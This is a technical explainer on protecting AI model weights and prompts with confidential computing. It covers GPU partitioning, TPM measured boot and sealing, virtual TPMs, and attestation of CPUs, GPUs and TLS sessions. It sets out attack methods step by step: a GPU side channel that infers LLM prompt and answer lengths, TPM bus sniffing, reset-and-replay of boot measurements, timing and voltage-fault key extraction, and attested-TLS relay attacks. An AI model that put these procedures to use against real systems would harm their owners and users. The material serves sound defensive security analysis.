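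The attacker can also estimate the length of an answer from the traces. A language model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, then produces the answer one token at a time. Launches are sparse during prefill and dense afterwards, so the attacker can see where prefill ends. For GPT-Neo 1.3B with answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the researchers estimated the exact number of output tokens with 97.4% accuracy. The length of prefill similarly indicates the length of the prompt, but less reliably across models. Prompt length was very difficult to estimate for Llama 3.2 1B because its prefill is so short.

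An attacker can use the lengths of the prompt and answer together to guess the task. For example, a long prompt with a short answer suggests a summary. But the attacker does not see the prompt, the answer or the weights, because the method measures only when the victim launches work and never reads the victim's memory.

The company's filter would reveal less than a chatbot would. If it answers every prompt with a one-word verdict, the output length is always the same. Another user of the same GPU could still learn when requests arrive and perhaps how long the prompts are, which could matter if the company considers its traffic figures confidential.

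The length estimates also assume that the victim handles one request at a time. If the filter processes eight prompts together, the attacker might see several different answer lengths but could not reliably match them to prompts. The researchers argue that MIG customers are likely to have light traffic and process requests one at a time. That is plausible for personal use, but a filter in front of a busy service would normally handle prompts in batches.

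The team ran its main tests with no other tenants on the GPU. It measured how additional tenants affected the covert channel but not how they affected the 94% and 97.4% results, so those two figures are closer to a best case for the attacker.

### Evictions still fail

Most cache attacks, like the TLB attack on virtual GPUs, work by watching which of the attacker's entries the victim evicts. Gu, Levine and colleagues also tested whether this works across MIG instances. They filled every set of one instance's L2 partition, ran many kinds of activity in the other instance and checked which entries had been evicted, repeating the check 1,000 times for each activity. Reads, writes, atomic operations and most driver operations evicted nothing. MIG's partitioning of the L2 cache therefore stops the most common form of cache attack.

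The exception was ending a CUDA program, which emptied the entire GPU's L2 cache, including other instances' partitions. Programs normally end only once, so the researchers consider this hard to use for spying. A tenant who repeatedly started and ended programs might be able to slow other tenants down, which would undermine NVIDIA's promise of predictable performance more than its promise of secrecy.

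### Which GPUs, and what helps

The H200 behaved like the H100. On the older A100 and A30, barriers still crossed between instances, but launching a kernel did not trigger one, so the covert channel worked but the attack on language models failed. The results were the same with drivers from August 2024 to July 2025. AMD's MI300X has a similar partitioning mode, CPX, but the team did not have the hardware to test it.

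NVIDIA received the report in June 2025 and allowed publication from October. It gave the researchers no details of a fix for Hopper, but said that MIG isolation on Blackwell is stronger and makes the signal harder to pick out. The paper includes no test on Blackwell.

The researchers suggest two defences, and neither is cheap:

- The customer can rent a second instance on the same GPU and have it issue barriers at random to bury the signal. The company would pay for two slices to protect one. Issuing the barriers from the filter's own instance would save that money, but would slow its memory accesses far more than those of its neighbours.
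- The developer can merge many short kernels into a few long ones, so there are fewer launches to observe. This takes a lot of work, and NVIDIA's closed libraries, such as cuDNN, launch short kernels anyway.

The company could more simply rent the whole GPU, run the filter in one instance, and use the rest for its own other small models. MIG would then contain faults and keep one service from slowing another, and no other customer would be on the chip to take measurements. If the filter's traffic is not very sensitive and the company trusts the host, sharing a Hopper GPU with other customers is a reasonable way to save money.

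### MIG together with GPU-CC

Combining MIG with confidential computing would protect a slice of a GPU from both the GPU's other users and the host. NVIDIA designed Hopper's version of MIG for this use and has advertised the combination for years, but its software documentation does not list it as supported.

The confusion goes back to early descriptions of the H100. Nertney (2023) warned in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that the early-access software might not support everything in the white paper. In *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user recalls that this first white paper had a figure showing several confidential tenants on one GPU, but could not find that case in the newer edition. The August 2025 edition, by Nertney and Mandakolathur, lists no MIG mode.

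NVIDIA's release notes from the same month, the best guide to what customers could run, list only the whole-GPU modes described earlier and do not mention MIG. MPS does not work with GPU-CC, although NVIDIA says it might add support later. Confidential containers, an early-access feature for running packaged applications inside confidential VMs, support only a single whole GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Platform Support*.

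In another forum thread, *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a user who had been using MIG wrote that the software reported it as unsupported once confidential computing was on. The reply was that the combination "is not currently supported". Gu, Levine and colleagues also wanted to test the combination, but wrote that NVIDIA had not yet released a driver for it.

NVIDIA's product page nevertheless says that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs isolate up to seven instances "with confidential computing". A customer should not rely on that claim until a driver's release notes list the mode. Until then, the company can either run its filter on a cheap MIG instance and trust the host, or rent a whole GPU with GPU-CC and leave most of it unused.

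If NVIDIA releases the combination, customers will need to know whether the barrier signal is still there. NVIDIA's threat model for GPU-CC includes a hostile host, which could run its own measuring program in a neighboring instance and keep other tenants away. This would recreate the quiet conditions in which Gu, Levine and colleagues obtained their results.

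## TPM 2.0: proving what booted and locking keys to it

With MIG, the company has to trust whoever runs the host. A TPM also leaves the host's operator in control, but it can give the company evidence of which software a machine started, and withhold a key if the machine started something else.

TPM 2.0 is an industry specification from the Trusted Computing Group for a device that generates random numbers, creates and stores keys, signs data and holds measurements in a set of registers. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) notes that the device's light design and slow connection to the processor make it unsuitable for high-throughput cryptography. A TPM can therefore protect a 32-byte key but could not decrypt 140 GB of weights in reasonable time. It does not encrypt the server's memory or isolate running programs from each other.

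TPMs come in three main forms, which all accept the same commands:

- A **discrete TPM** is a separate chip on the motherboard. Wires called a bus connect it to the processor.
- A **firmware TPM** is software on a security processor inside the main chip or chipset, such as Intel's Management Engine or AMD's Secure Processor. Some newer designs, such as Microsoft's Pluton, build the TPM into the processor itself.
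- A **virtual TPM** (vTPM) is software that gives a virtual machine the same functions.

### Recording the boot

Secure Boot, which most PCs and servers support, checks signatures and refuses to start unapproved software. Measured boot lets any software start but records what ran. From power-on, each piece of code measures the next one and adds the result to a platform configuration register (PCR) before running it (Osborn and Challener, 2013).

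A TPM has 24 of these registers. As with TDX's runtime registers, software can only extend them:

PCR_new = Hash(PCR_old || measurement)

The sign || joins two values end to end. Suppose one register starts at zero, b is the hash of the approved bootloader, b′ is the hash of an altered one, and k is the hash of the kernel:

| Step | Approved bootloader | Altered bootloader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power on | 0 | 0 |
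| The firmware measures the bootloader | P1 = Hash(0 \|\| b) | Q1 = Hash(0 \|\| b′) |
| The bootloader measures the kernel | P2 = Hash(P1 \|\| k) | Q2 = Hash(Q1 \|\| k) |

The kernel is the same in both cases, but P2 and Q2 differ because each value depends on the one before it. The altered bootloader runs the last step, so it could load a malicious kernel and report the hash of the approved one. The result would still be Q2, because the firmware recorded b′ before the bootloader ran. To get P2 instead, the bootloader would have to find a value x such that Hash(Q1 || x) = P2, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ guesses with SHA-256.

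Only a TPM reset returns the register to zero. That normally happens when the whole machine restarts, and the firmware then measures the bootloader again. A customer has to trust the code that makes the first measurement, because nothing earlier can check it.

### Quotes and the event log

To check a machine remotely, the company's key server sends a nonce and a list of registers. The TPM signs the nonce and the current register values to produce a quote.

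A register holds only a hash, so the machine also sends an event log that lists each measurement and what it refers to. The machine keeps this log in ordinary storage because the TPM has little memory. Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, describe three checks for the verifier:

1. The signature is valid, and the certificates lead back to a trusted TPM manufacturer.
2. The hashes in the log belong to known components.
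3. Replaying the log, one extension at a time, gives the values in the quote.

An attacker can edit the log, but the replay then gives the wrong result.

The manufacturer gives each TPM an endorsement key and usually a certificate for it, and a separate attestation key signs the quotes. The verifier needs to know that both keys belong to the same TPM, or an attacker could pair a genuine certificate with a key of their own. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (Narayanan, Almási and colleagues, 2023) describes how Keylime, an open-source attestation tool, checks this. When a machine registers, Keylime sends it a secret constructed so that the machine can return it correctly only if its TPM and attestation key are genuine.

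A successful replay shows that the log agrees with the quote, but not that every component took the measurements it should have. Lacko and Švenda tested this by running Linux in a virtual machine with a software TPM, using a relay between the two to record every command. Their tests covered systemd, the program that starts services on many Linux systems, from version 245 (2020) to version 258 (2025). They found undocumented changes in behaviour and no common pattern of TPM use. Some systems measured their services inconsistently, which prevented reliable attestation and automatic unlocking of encrypted disks.

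That kind of fault would lock the company out of its own weights. Before relying on a Linux image, the company should boot it many times and check that it produces the same register values each time.

### Sealing the disk key for the weights

Sealing encrypts a secret so that the TPM releases it only under set conditions, usually that certain PCRs hold expected values. The encrypted secret can sit on an ordinary disk, because only the TPM has the key to open it. For the company's server, it would work like this:

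1. The company decides which software it approves: the firmware, bootloader, kernel, GPU driver and model server. It works out the PCR values that this software produces.
2. The TPM seals the disk key for the weights to those values, and the server stores the sealed key beside the encrypted weights.
3. At each boot, every component measures the next one before running it.
4. The kernel asks the TPM for the disk key. The TPM compares its registers with the expected values and releases the key only if they match.

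Someone who steals the disk cannot open the sealed key without that server's TPM. Booting the server from their own USB stick doesn't work either, because the TPM won't release the key when the register values are wrong.

The kernel must measure the model server before it requests the key. Otherwise, the TPM would release the key regardless of which model server ran next. The company should therefore keep the model server on a separate system disk, which the kernel can measure while the weights are still locked.

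BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, seals its key to PCR 11 while that register is still zero, then extends the register once it has the key (Werling, Zahin and Seifert, 2025, *Not Discrete Enough*). Software that runs later therefore cannot get the key from the TPM again.

Sealing makes updates harder because a new kernel changes the register values. The company has to seal the key to the new values before restarting the server, and keep a recovery copy elsewhere in case it makes a mistake.

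### After the boot

Once the TPM releases the disk key, an administrator with the right privileges or an attacker who exploits a bug in the model server can read the key and the decrypted weights in the server's memory.

A later quote would not reveal a break-in that happened after boot. Suppose the server boots the approved software at 9:00 and an attacker breaks in at 11:00 without restarting it. If the key server asks for a quote at noon, the TPM signs the new nonce, but the PCR values are still those from 9:00. The nonce proves only that the signature is recent, and the software may have changed since it was measured.

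Linux can narrow this gap with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which keeps measuring files after boot, such as programs and kernel modules as they load. If the attacker started a new program, its hash would appear in the next quote. But Narayanan and colleagues point out that IMA measures only files, so it misses an attack that takes over a program already in memory. IMA would also show nothing unusual if an administrator read the memory with a debugging tool from the approved image, so the company should leave such tools out of the image.

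Even if a quote reveals an intruder, it cannot protect a key that the TPM has already released. The company can stop sending keys to that server, but it cannot take back any weights the intruder has already copied.

### Tapping the wires to a discrete TPM

When a discrete TPM releases a key, it sends the key to the processor over a bus, unencrypted by default. An attacker with a probe can read the key there, which is called bus sniffing. NVISO's *Wake up and smell the BitLocker keys* (2024) demonstrates this on a Dell business laptop, chosen as typical of corporate machines with a discrete TPM. Werling and colleagues put the cost of the simplest equipment at about $10.

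The same weakness also affects some industrial computers that run Linux. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0714* (February 2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes it in Moxa computers that unlock their disks with a key from a discrete TPM.

TPM 2.0 already includes a remedy, parameter encryption. The TPM and the software that calls it agree on a session key and encrypt the sensitive parts of each message. The software has to request this, and much of it has not. Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity's *TPM Sniffing Attacks Against Non-Bitlocker Targets*, an older comparison of BitLocker with five Linux-based tools, found that parameter encryption "simply isn't used in practice". Dell has since cited Ubuntu as a system that does use it.

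Parameter encryption is also easy to set up wrongly. Moxa added it in response to its vulnerability, but according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-9266* entry, the firmware left out a step when it set up the session, so the encryption protected nothing. A company that relies on parameter encryption should probe the bus to confirm that the key no longer appears there.

### Resetting the TPM and replaying the boot

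Measured boot assumes that the TPM resets only when the whole machine does. Werling and colleagues broke this assumption on a Lenovo laptop and a desktop workstation, both with discrete TPMs and Windows 11:

1. They booted their own Linux system from a USB stick and copied the event log.
2. They reset the TPM while Linux kept running. On the laptop they briefly connected one pin to ground, and on the workstation they interrupted the TPM's power supply. All the registers returned to zero.
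3. They extended the registers with the measurements from the log. One entry needed changing, because the log showed the certificate that had approved Linux. They calculated the entry for Windows from a certificate that Microsoft publishes.
4. They asked the TPM for the BitLocker key, and it released the key because the registers matched.

The attack took less than ten minutes of physical access and at most $5 of equipment. Parameter encryption does not help, because the attacker opens a valid session rather than listening to someone else's. A BIOS password adds little, since an attacker can often clear it with a jumper on the motherboard.

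The idea dates from 2004, when Bernhard Kauer found he could reset an earlier type of TPM separately from the rest of the machine. He pointed out that this defeats remote attestation as well as sealing. After a reset, the TPM would sign a quote with a genuine key, but the quote would contain register values for a boot that never happened. Werling and colleagues also cite 2024 research in which software alone reset discrete TPMs, which could let an administrator carry out the attack remotely.

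A PIN stops the attack because the TPM then needs something the attacker cannot reconstruct from the log. But *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) notes that a PIN on a server requires somebody to be present at every restart, even for a routine update. The company could instead have its key server supply part of the key over the network. A forged quote might fool the key server too, but the company would at least have a record of the unplanned restart.

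### Extracting keys from inside the TPM

TPM-Fail (Moghimi et al.) extracted signing keys by measuring how long a TPM took to sign. Like WireTap, it targeted the secret number k used in each ECDSA signature, because anyone who learns k can compute the private key. The vulnerable TPMs finished slightly sooner when k began with several zero bits, so the timing revealed part of k for some signatures. The researchers then used a lattice method to recover the whole key from those signatures.

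Recovering a private key from Intel's firmware TPM by timing its signatures took about 1,300 signatures and less than two minutes. A discrete TPM from STMicroelectronics needed fewer than 40,000 signatures, even though it was certified to security requirements that included resistance to timing attacks. Timing 45,000 connection attempts over a local network also revealed the private key of a VPN server with an Intel firmware TPM. Both manufacturers issued updates in 2019. An attacker who recovered an attestation key in the same way could sign quotes with any register values.

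In faulTPM, Jacob and colleagues extracted the entire stored contents of AMD's firmware TPM. It runs on the Secure Processor, the same component that generates SEV-SNP's guest keys. They briefly lowered the processor's voltage while it was checking AMD's root key, which made it accept their own key instead. They could then run their own code and obtain a secret, unique to that processor, that unlocks the TPM's data on the motherboard's BIOS chip.

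The attack equipment cost about $195. The team needed two to three hours to attack a new device and about 15 minutes to repeat the attack on a device whose secret they already had. They tested three laptop and desktop systems with Zen 2 or Zen 3 Ryzen processors, not servers. AMD cannot fix the flaw with a firmware update, because the processor checks the root key in permanent boot code.

Sealing offered no protection against this attack. The TPM's code checks the register values and the PIN, but neither is part of the key that encrypts the secret, so an attacker with the TPM's own keys can skip the checks. BitLocker also encrypts its key with the PIN outside the TPM, so an attacker still has to guess the PIN. Guessing a four-digit PIN would take an estimated half a second, compared with 3.5 days on a TPM that still limited attempts. A long passphrase would take much longer to guess.

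| Attack | Target | What the attacker gets | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bus sniffing | Discrete TPMs | The key, as it crosses the bus | Parameter encryption, or a PIN |
| Reset and replay | Discrete TPMs | False PCR values, and keys sealed to them | A PIN, or a TPM inside the processor |
| TPM-Fail | Intel's firmware TPM and an STMicroelectronics chip | Private signing keys | Updates from both manufacturers |
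| faulTPM | AMD's firmware TPM on Zen 2 and Zen 3 | All stored keys and sealed secrets | No firmware fix; a strong passphrase limits the damage |

Researchers disagree on which type of TPM is safer. In 2023, Jacob and colleagues generally preferred discrete TPMs, because nobody had extracted the full contents of one and they make even a short PIN useful. Two of those colleagues, Werling and Seifert, argued with Zahin in 2025 that a TPM inside the processor is better. In both papers, the researchers consider attacks on a discrete TPM's bus easier than attacks on a firmware TPM, which favors the firmware TPM for a server that restarts without a PIN. The 2023 argument matters more for private keys that never leave the TPM, such as the attestation key.

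### A virtual TPM run by the host

A virtual machine usually gets a virtual TPM (vTPM), because many virtual machines share one physical machine. The hypervisor often runs the vTPM as an ordinary program on the host. This works if the customer trusts the provider, since an intruder who controls only the guest can't reach the vTPM.

A vTPM gives no protection from a host that can read its memory. A malicious administrator could copy the attestation key and sign a quote with any register values, or read a sealed disk key without meeting its conditions. The host also carries the messages between the VM and the vTPM and could change them. In the running example, the host could boot an altered model server while the vTPM reported the approved one.

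Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a software vTPM, managed by Google, that covers the bootloader and kernel. The SEV-SNP report covers the hardware and firmware, so a customer who relies on the vTPM for everything after the firmware is trusting Google for that part. With TDX, the runtime registers record the rest of the boot chain, and the hardware report covers those registers too.

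### A virtual TPM inside the confidential VM

The provider or customer can keep the vTPM out of the host's reach by running it inside the confidential VM, in memory that the host cannot read. The vTPM must also be isolated from the guest's kernel, because a compromised kernel could otherwise rewrite the record of its own boot. Narayanan and colleagues built such a vTPM for SEV-SNP by adding it to the service module at privilege level 0.

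A new vTPM has no manufacturer to certify its endorsement key, so the researchers used AMD's signature instead:

1. The vTPM creates a new endorsement key at boot. It takes its random numbers directly from the processor, because the host could influence most other sources available to a VM.
2. It asks the Secure Processor for an attestation report and puts a hash of the public endorsement key in the 64 bytes that a guest can fill in.
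3. It stores the report where a physical TPM would keep its manufacturer's certificate.
4. The verifier checks AMD's signature and the measurement, which covers the service module and the vTPM code. It also checks that the request came from level 0.

The last check matters because the guest's kernel can also request reports, and a compromised kernel could otherwise present one containing the hash of its own key. After these checks, the vTPM works like a physical one, and Narayanan and colleagues had to change only a small part of Keylime. The vTPM and the operating system exchange commands through encrypted memory, so the host cannot read or change them.

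The link is only as reliable as the hardware report. The researchers used Milan-generation EPYC 7543 processors. An attacker with the root seed of a Milan chip could forge a report that makes a vTPM they control appear genuine.

Microsoft uses a similar design for confidential VMs on Azure, with both SEV-SNP and TDX. The vTPM runs in a paravisor, a layer of Microsoft's software inside the VM. The hardware report identifies the paravisor and the VM's firmware, and contains a hash that covers the vTPM's public attestation key. That key signs a quote that covers the guest operating system. Customers can verify this evidence with Microsoft's own service or with another verifier, such as Intel's Trust Authority, which checks the vTPM's quote against the key in the TDX quote.

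This removes Azure's host software from the trusted computing base but leaves Microsoft in it, because Microsoft writes the paravisor.

### What a virtual TPM keeps between boots

A physical TPM keeps its keys when the power goes off, but a virtual one has to store them, normally on a disk that the host controls. Encrypting the stored state hides the keys, but the host could still restore an old copy, and the VM needs a way to get the decryption key when it starts.

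Microsoft says that when an Azure VM boots, its hardware report goes to an attestation service. If the measurements are acceptable, the service issues a token that releases keys from a Microsoft key store, and those keys decrypt the saved vTPM state. The VM can then unseal its disk key as a physical machine would. The customer can manage the keys, but their release depends on Microsoft's attestation service.

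Narayanan and colleagues avoided the problem with a vTPM that saves no state between boots. It creates new keys each time, so the host has no old state to steal or restore, but a secret sealed before a restart can't be unsealed afterward.

| Virtual TPM | Who runs it | Link to the hardware report | What survives a restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the host | The provider, outside the VM | None that keeps the host out | State stored by the host |
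| Azure confidential VMs | Microsoft's paravisor, inside the VM | Hash that covers the attestation key | Encrypted state, unlocked after attestation |
| Narayanan and colleagues' design | The service module, inside the VM | Hash of the endorsement key | Nothing |

The company would lose little by choosing a vTPM that saves no state between restarts. Its key server would have to approve the VM and resend the weights key after every restart, but it could then refuse a VM whose firmware had become outdated since the last boot.

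## Checking the whole machine before releasing the model key

Each chip maker signs evidence only about its own product. The company's key server therefore receives a report on the processor, eight reports on the GPUs and perhaps a quote from a virtual TPM. It has to decide whether they all describe the same machine, and whether that machine should get the key to the model weights.

### The key release, message by message

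Suppose the company's VM runs under TDX, has eight NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and includes a virtual TPM that the host cannot reach. The encrypted weights are already on the provider's storage.

1. The provider starts the VM from the company's image. NVIDIA's driver in the VM opens an encrypted session with each GPU.
2. The VM contacts the key server, which replies with a nonce.
3. The VM generates a key pair in private memory. It requests a CPU quote and puts Hash(nonce || public key) in the 64 bytes that a guest can fill in.
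4. The VM passes the nonce to each GPU and gets back eight signed reports. It also asks the virtual TPM for a quote over the same nonce.
5. The VM sends all of this to the key server, along with the GPUs' certificates, the TPM event log and the public key.
6. The key server checks each item and sends nothing if any check fails.
7. If everything passes, the key server encrypts the weights key with the VM's public key ("wraps" it) and sends the result.
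8. The VM unwraps the key, marks the GPUs as ready and starts decrypting the 140 GB of weights.

As in the simpler exchange described earlier, the host can block these messages but cannot open the wrapped key.

Step 6 involves these checks:

| Check | CPU quote (TDX) | GPU report | Virtual TPM quote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certificate chain | Leads from the quote's signing key to Intel's root | Five certificates, ending at NVIDIA's root | The CPU quote contains a hash that covers the TPM's signing key |
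| Revocation | Intel's revocation lists | NVIDIA's online status service | Depends on the CPU quote |
| Reference measurements | Module, launch and runtime measurements match the company's list | Measurements match NVIDIA's manifests | The event log replays correctly and lists only approved software |
| Firmware level | Intel's status for the platform, and the company's own minimum | Driver and VBIOS (start-up firmware) versions | The CPU quote's measurements cover the TPM's code |
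| Debug flag | Off | Off, with development mode also off | None of its own; the VM's flag applies |

### NVIDIA's certificates and reference manifests

NVIDIA fuses a unique device identity key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which signs its reports. The identity key signs the attestation key's certificate. Gu and colleagues traced how a verifier inside the VM checks an H100:

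1. The verifier collects five certificates. Those for the attestation key and the device identity come from the GPU. The other three, for the provisioner, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root, come from the driver.
2. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a chain that ends at an attacker's root.
3. It checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
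4. It requests the report and checks its signature. The report contains 64 measurement records and a block that identifies the driver and VBIOS versions.
5. It downloads a reference integrity manifest (RIM) for each of those versions from NVIDIA. A manifest is a signed list of acceptable hashes.
6. It checks the manifests' signatures and certificates, then compares the report's measurements with the lists. One mismatch fails the GPU.

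The matching version may still be old, so the company should set its own minimum, as it does for the processor.

In Intel's (2026) sample result for Blackwell GPUs, the GPUs' own certificates expire in the year 9999. In practice, NVIDIA can therefore withdraw trust from a GPU's identity only by revoking its certificate, and a verifier that skips the revocation check would miss the revocation. The certificates behind the sample's manifests expire in late 2027, so a company that stays on the same driver for years might find that its GPUs start to fail attestation although nothing on the server has changed.

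### Valid reports from two different machines

TEE.fail demonstrated that a host can pass off a report from another computer's GPU as its own. The nonce does not prevent this, because the host can forward it to any GPU it can reach. Neither the CPU quote nor the GPU report identifies which GPU is attached to which VM.

The driver in the VM links the CPU quote to the GPU's report. The driver and the GPU derive session keys that the host does not have, and the driver sends the weights only when they are encrypted with those keys. If the verifier also collects the GPU's report through this driver, the report describes the GPU that will receive the weights. The key server cannot observe this remotely, so it relies on the CPU quote to show that the VM is running the approved driver and verifier.

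The CPU quote has to cover the driver because the GPU report does not. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study by the Greek security company CENSUS, explains that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware the driver loaded, but not the driver. A tampered driver could load genuine firmware and still interfere with the session keys. The launch measurement does not cover the driver either, so the key server also has to check the runtime registers, or a measured image that verifies the disk. Otherwise it has no evidence that the nine reports belong together.

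CENSUS linked the reports in its own tests through a TLS certificate:

1. The client sends a nonce. A server program in the VM creates a certificate and puts the nonce and the certificate's hash in the CPU quote.
2. The client checks the quote, then opens an HTTPS connection and confirms that the server presents the same certificate.
3. The client asks for the GPU's attestation result over that connection, so it knows that the result comes from the VM it has just checked.

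In this design, the VM's server program chose the nonce for the GPU, so the client relied on that program to make sure the GPU report was recent. A key server that supplies the nonce for every report can check this itself.

Intel offers a ready-made combined check called composite attestation. Software in the VM collects evidence from the processor and up to eight GPUs and sends it to Intel's verification service, Trust Authority. Intel checks the TDX quote, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service and returns one signed token with both results. This saves the company work, but the software collects the two kinds of evidence independently, so the link between the devices still depends on the measured driver.

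The combination also makes the company's restarts depend on NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token, and the nonce may expire while the VM waits. Intel can use a local GPU verifier instead, but that verifier still needs manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA.

### A genuine report on someone else's connection

A host that only relays the wrapped key cannot use it. But many services send their secrets through an ordinary TLS connection once attestation has succeeded, a method known as attested TLS. The company's users would send their prompts this way, so they need to know that the connection ends inside the VM they checked.

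TLS 1.3 uses a Diffie-Hellman exchange, as the VM and the GPU do. The user's computer sends gˣ, the server replies with gʸ, and both derive the session keys from gˣʸ. The server also signs the exchange with the private key that belongs to its certificate. Suppose the VM's attestation report contains the user's nonce and a hash of the certificate's public key, and an attacker has a copy of the private key. The attacker can then read the prompts:

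1. The attacker intercepts the user's connection, replies with a value gᵃ of their own and signs the exchange with the copied key.
2. The user's software sends a nonce. The attacker forwards it to the real VM and passes back the VM's report.
3. The report is genuine and the public key matches, so the user's software sends the prompt. It encrypts the prompt with keys derived from gˣᵃ, which the attacker also has.
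4. The attacker reads the prompt, sends it to the VM over a separate connection and returns the VM's answer.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* that the user gets a correct answer and has no reason to suspect anything. The report covers the certificate's key, which the attacker has copied, but not the exchange that produced the session keys.

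Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) presented relay attacks of this kind in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* at an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) meeting on 19 July 2026. They considered seven choices for what to put in the report and used ProVerif, a tool that automatically searches protocols for attacks. They describe every industry implementation they list as vulnerable. Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI and a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium put a nonce and the server's public key in the report. According to the researchers, Meta's AI service used only the nonce from the TLS handshake. An attacker can relay that nonce to a genuine machine without stealing the machine's key.

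NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, first published on 26 March 2026, covers only Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both SEV-SNP and TDX. The attacker must first extract the VM's temporary TLS key, for instance through physical access, a transient execution attack or another side channel. No patch existed when the entry appeared, and a redesign in version 0.7.0 had not removed the weakness.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the fault is in how the protocol binds attestation to a connection, not in the hardware's root of trust. Van Lare's employer, Anjuna, sells a competing design, but the description fits the attack. The hardware attacks described earlier still matter, because they are one way to obtain the TLS key. Software can also leak the key, and Sardar and colleagues point out that some operators supply it to the VM from outside, which leaves a copy outside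 the VM's protection.

### Proposed repairs

The main proposal moves attestation to just after the TLS handshake. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, use a TLS function called an exporter, which derives a value from a connection's secrets. Both ends of one connection get the same value. The VM includes this in its report:

B = Hash( public key || TLS-Exporter("Attestation", context, 32) )

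The context contains the verifier's nonce, and 32 is the length of the exported value in bytes. The relay attack uses two connections, one between the user and the attacker and one between the attacker and the VM. These have different secrets even if the attacker has copied the certificate's key, so the VM's value does not match the one the user's software computes, and the software rejects the report before it sends a prompt.

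According to Sardar and colleagues, attestation during the handshake cannot give the same assurance, because the keys that protect application data depend on handshake messages that the server has not yet sent when it produces the evidence. Sheffer and co-authors (2026) are still developing a draft for attestation during the handshake, though Sardar and colleagues list it as vulnerable. Sardar (2026) argues in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* that a secure version would need changes to TLS that the IETF working group's charter forbids. Sardar co-authored the competing proposal, so this is one side's view of an open debate.

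Opponents of the later check object that it adds a round trip, and that a delay just after connecting can disrupt streaming applications. Measurements by Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems, reproduced in Sardar's comparison, suggest that the round trip matters little when the machines are close together. A plain connection to a neighbouring machine took under 2 milliseconds, while setting up the connection and producing the evidence took a median of 140 milliseconds with SEV-SNP and 1,020 with TDX. Verifying the TDX evidence took another 340 milliseconds. The comparison has no results for users on another continent.

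According to Sardar, Google, Microsoft and the confidential computing platform SCONE already attest after the handshake, but in July 2026 the common method was still an individual draft, not a standard. Reddy and Tschofenig (2026) had only just revised a companion draft, *Application-Layer Transport for Exported Authenticators and Attestation*, on how applications should carry the messages.

Gu, Chen and colleagues propose a fix, TLSLatch, that requires no changes to existing applications or TLS libraries. It puts a hash of the server's current value gʸ in the report and holds back outgoing data on the user's computer until the report has passed. An attacker who substitutes gᵃ fails the check, but one who steals y still passes, though only for that connection. The team tested TLSLatch on confidential VMs from the Chinese chip maker Hygon, not on SEV-SNP or TDX.

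*TEE Anchor* (2026) instead proves which organisation owns the attested machine. This is meant to stop diversion, in which an attacker steers the connection to a different machine. The paper argues that diversion is dangerous only if the attacker can physically attack that machine, and that proof of ownership by a trustworthy organisation also counters relays. The claim about relays holds if a physical attack is the only way to get the TLS key, but proof of ownership would not help a company whose key leaked through a software bug.

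The company can avoid the relay for the weights key without waiting for a standard if the VM generates a new key pair after each start, uses it only for the key release and never imports a private key. This does not stop diversion, in which the host starts the company's image on a server it can probe. The VM is still genuine, so the key server will release the key to it unless the server also checks the processor against a list of approved machines.

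### Who can still approve the wrong machine

Even with a sound protocol, the company depends on several parties that could release the key by mistake or on purpose.

**Chip makers.** Intel keeps a copy of a provisioning secret that it fuses into each processor. CENSUS found that Intel can use this secret to derive the private key that certifies a machine's quotes, and could therefore re-sign an altered quote without breaking the certificate chain. CENSUS considers this unlikely and advises clients to check the measurements themselves. This helps against a careless verification service, but not against Intel or anyone who steals or demands its keys, because a forger would fill in the measurements the company expects. The company must similarly trust NVIDIA for the GPU, since NVIDIA issues the device certificates and decides which ones to revoke.

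**The verification service.** A client that accepts Intel's token without comparing it with the original quote trusts an online service instead of the hardware. CENSUS found and reported a bug in Intel's service, apparently an honest mistake. The company can avoid the service by downloading Intel's certificates and revocation lists and checking the quote with open-source software, though it would still depend on Intel's keys.

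Whoever controls the key service's rules can release the key to any machine. If the cloud provider runs the service, the provider is back in the trusted computing base. Schambach and colleagues run their key service in its own TEE, and the customer attests it before uploading the rules and secrets. When a VM starts, the service checks the reports from the VM and its GPUs, then issues a signing key to a module in the VM's kernel. The module hashes the running application and signs the result, and the service releases the decryption key only if the hash matches the rules. An attacker who can forge CPU quotes could still imitate the key service, so the customer is safer running it on its own premises.

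A key server can refuse to release the key at the next restart, whereas CENSUS notes that nobody outside the VM can revoke a key sealed to a virtual TPM. However, the VM cannot start while the key server is unreachable.

NVIDIA publishes manifests of expected measurements for the GPU, Intel publishes the expected values for the TDX module, and the cloud provider usually publishes those for the VM's firmware. Anyone who can add a hash to one of these lists can get altered software approved without forging a report.

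### Finding out what a measurement means

The company builds its own image, so it knows what the hash stands for, but its users can't tell from the 48-byte hash alone whether prompt logging is off.

The company could publish the image. Users, or researchers on their behalf, could then hash it, compare the result with the attestation report and examine the programs inside. Compiled programs are hard to read, so the company could also publish the source code with instructions for a reproducible build. Anyone could then confirm that the published source produces the measured image.

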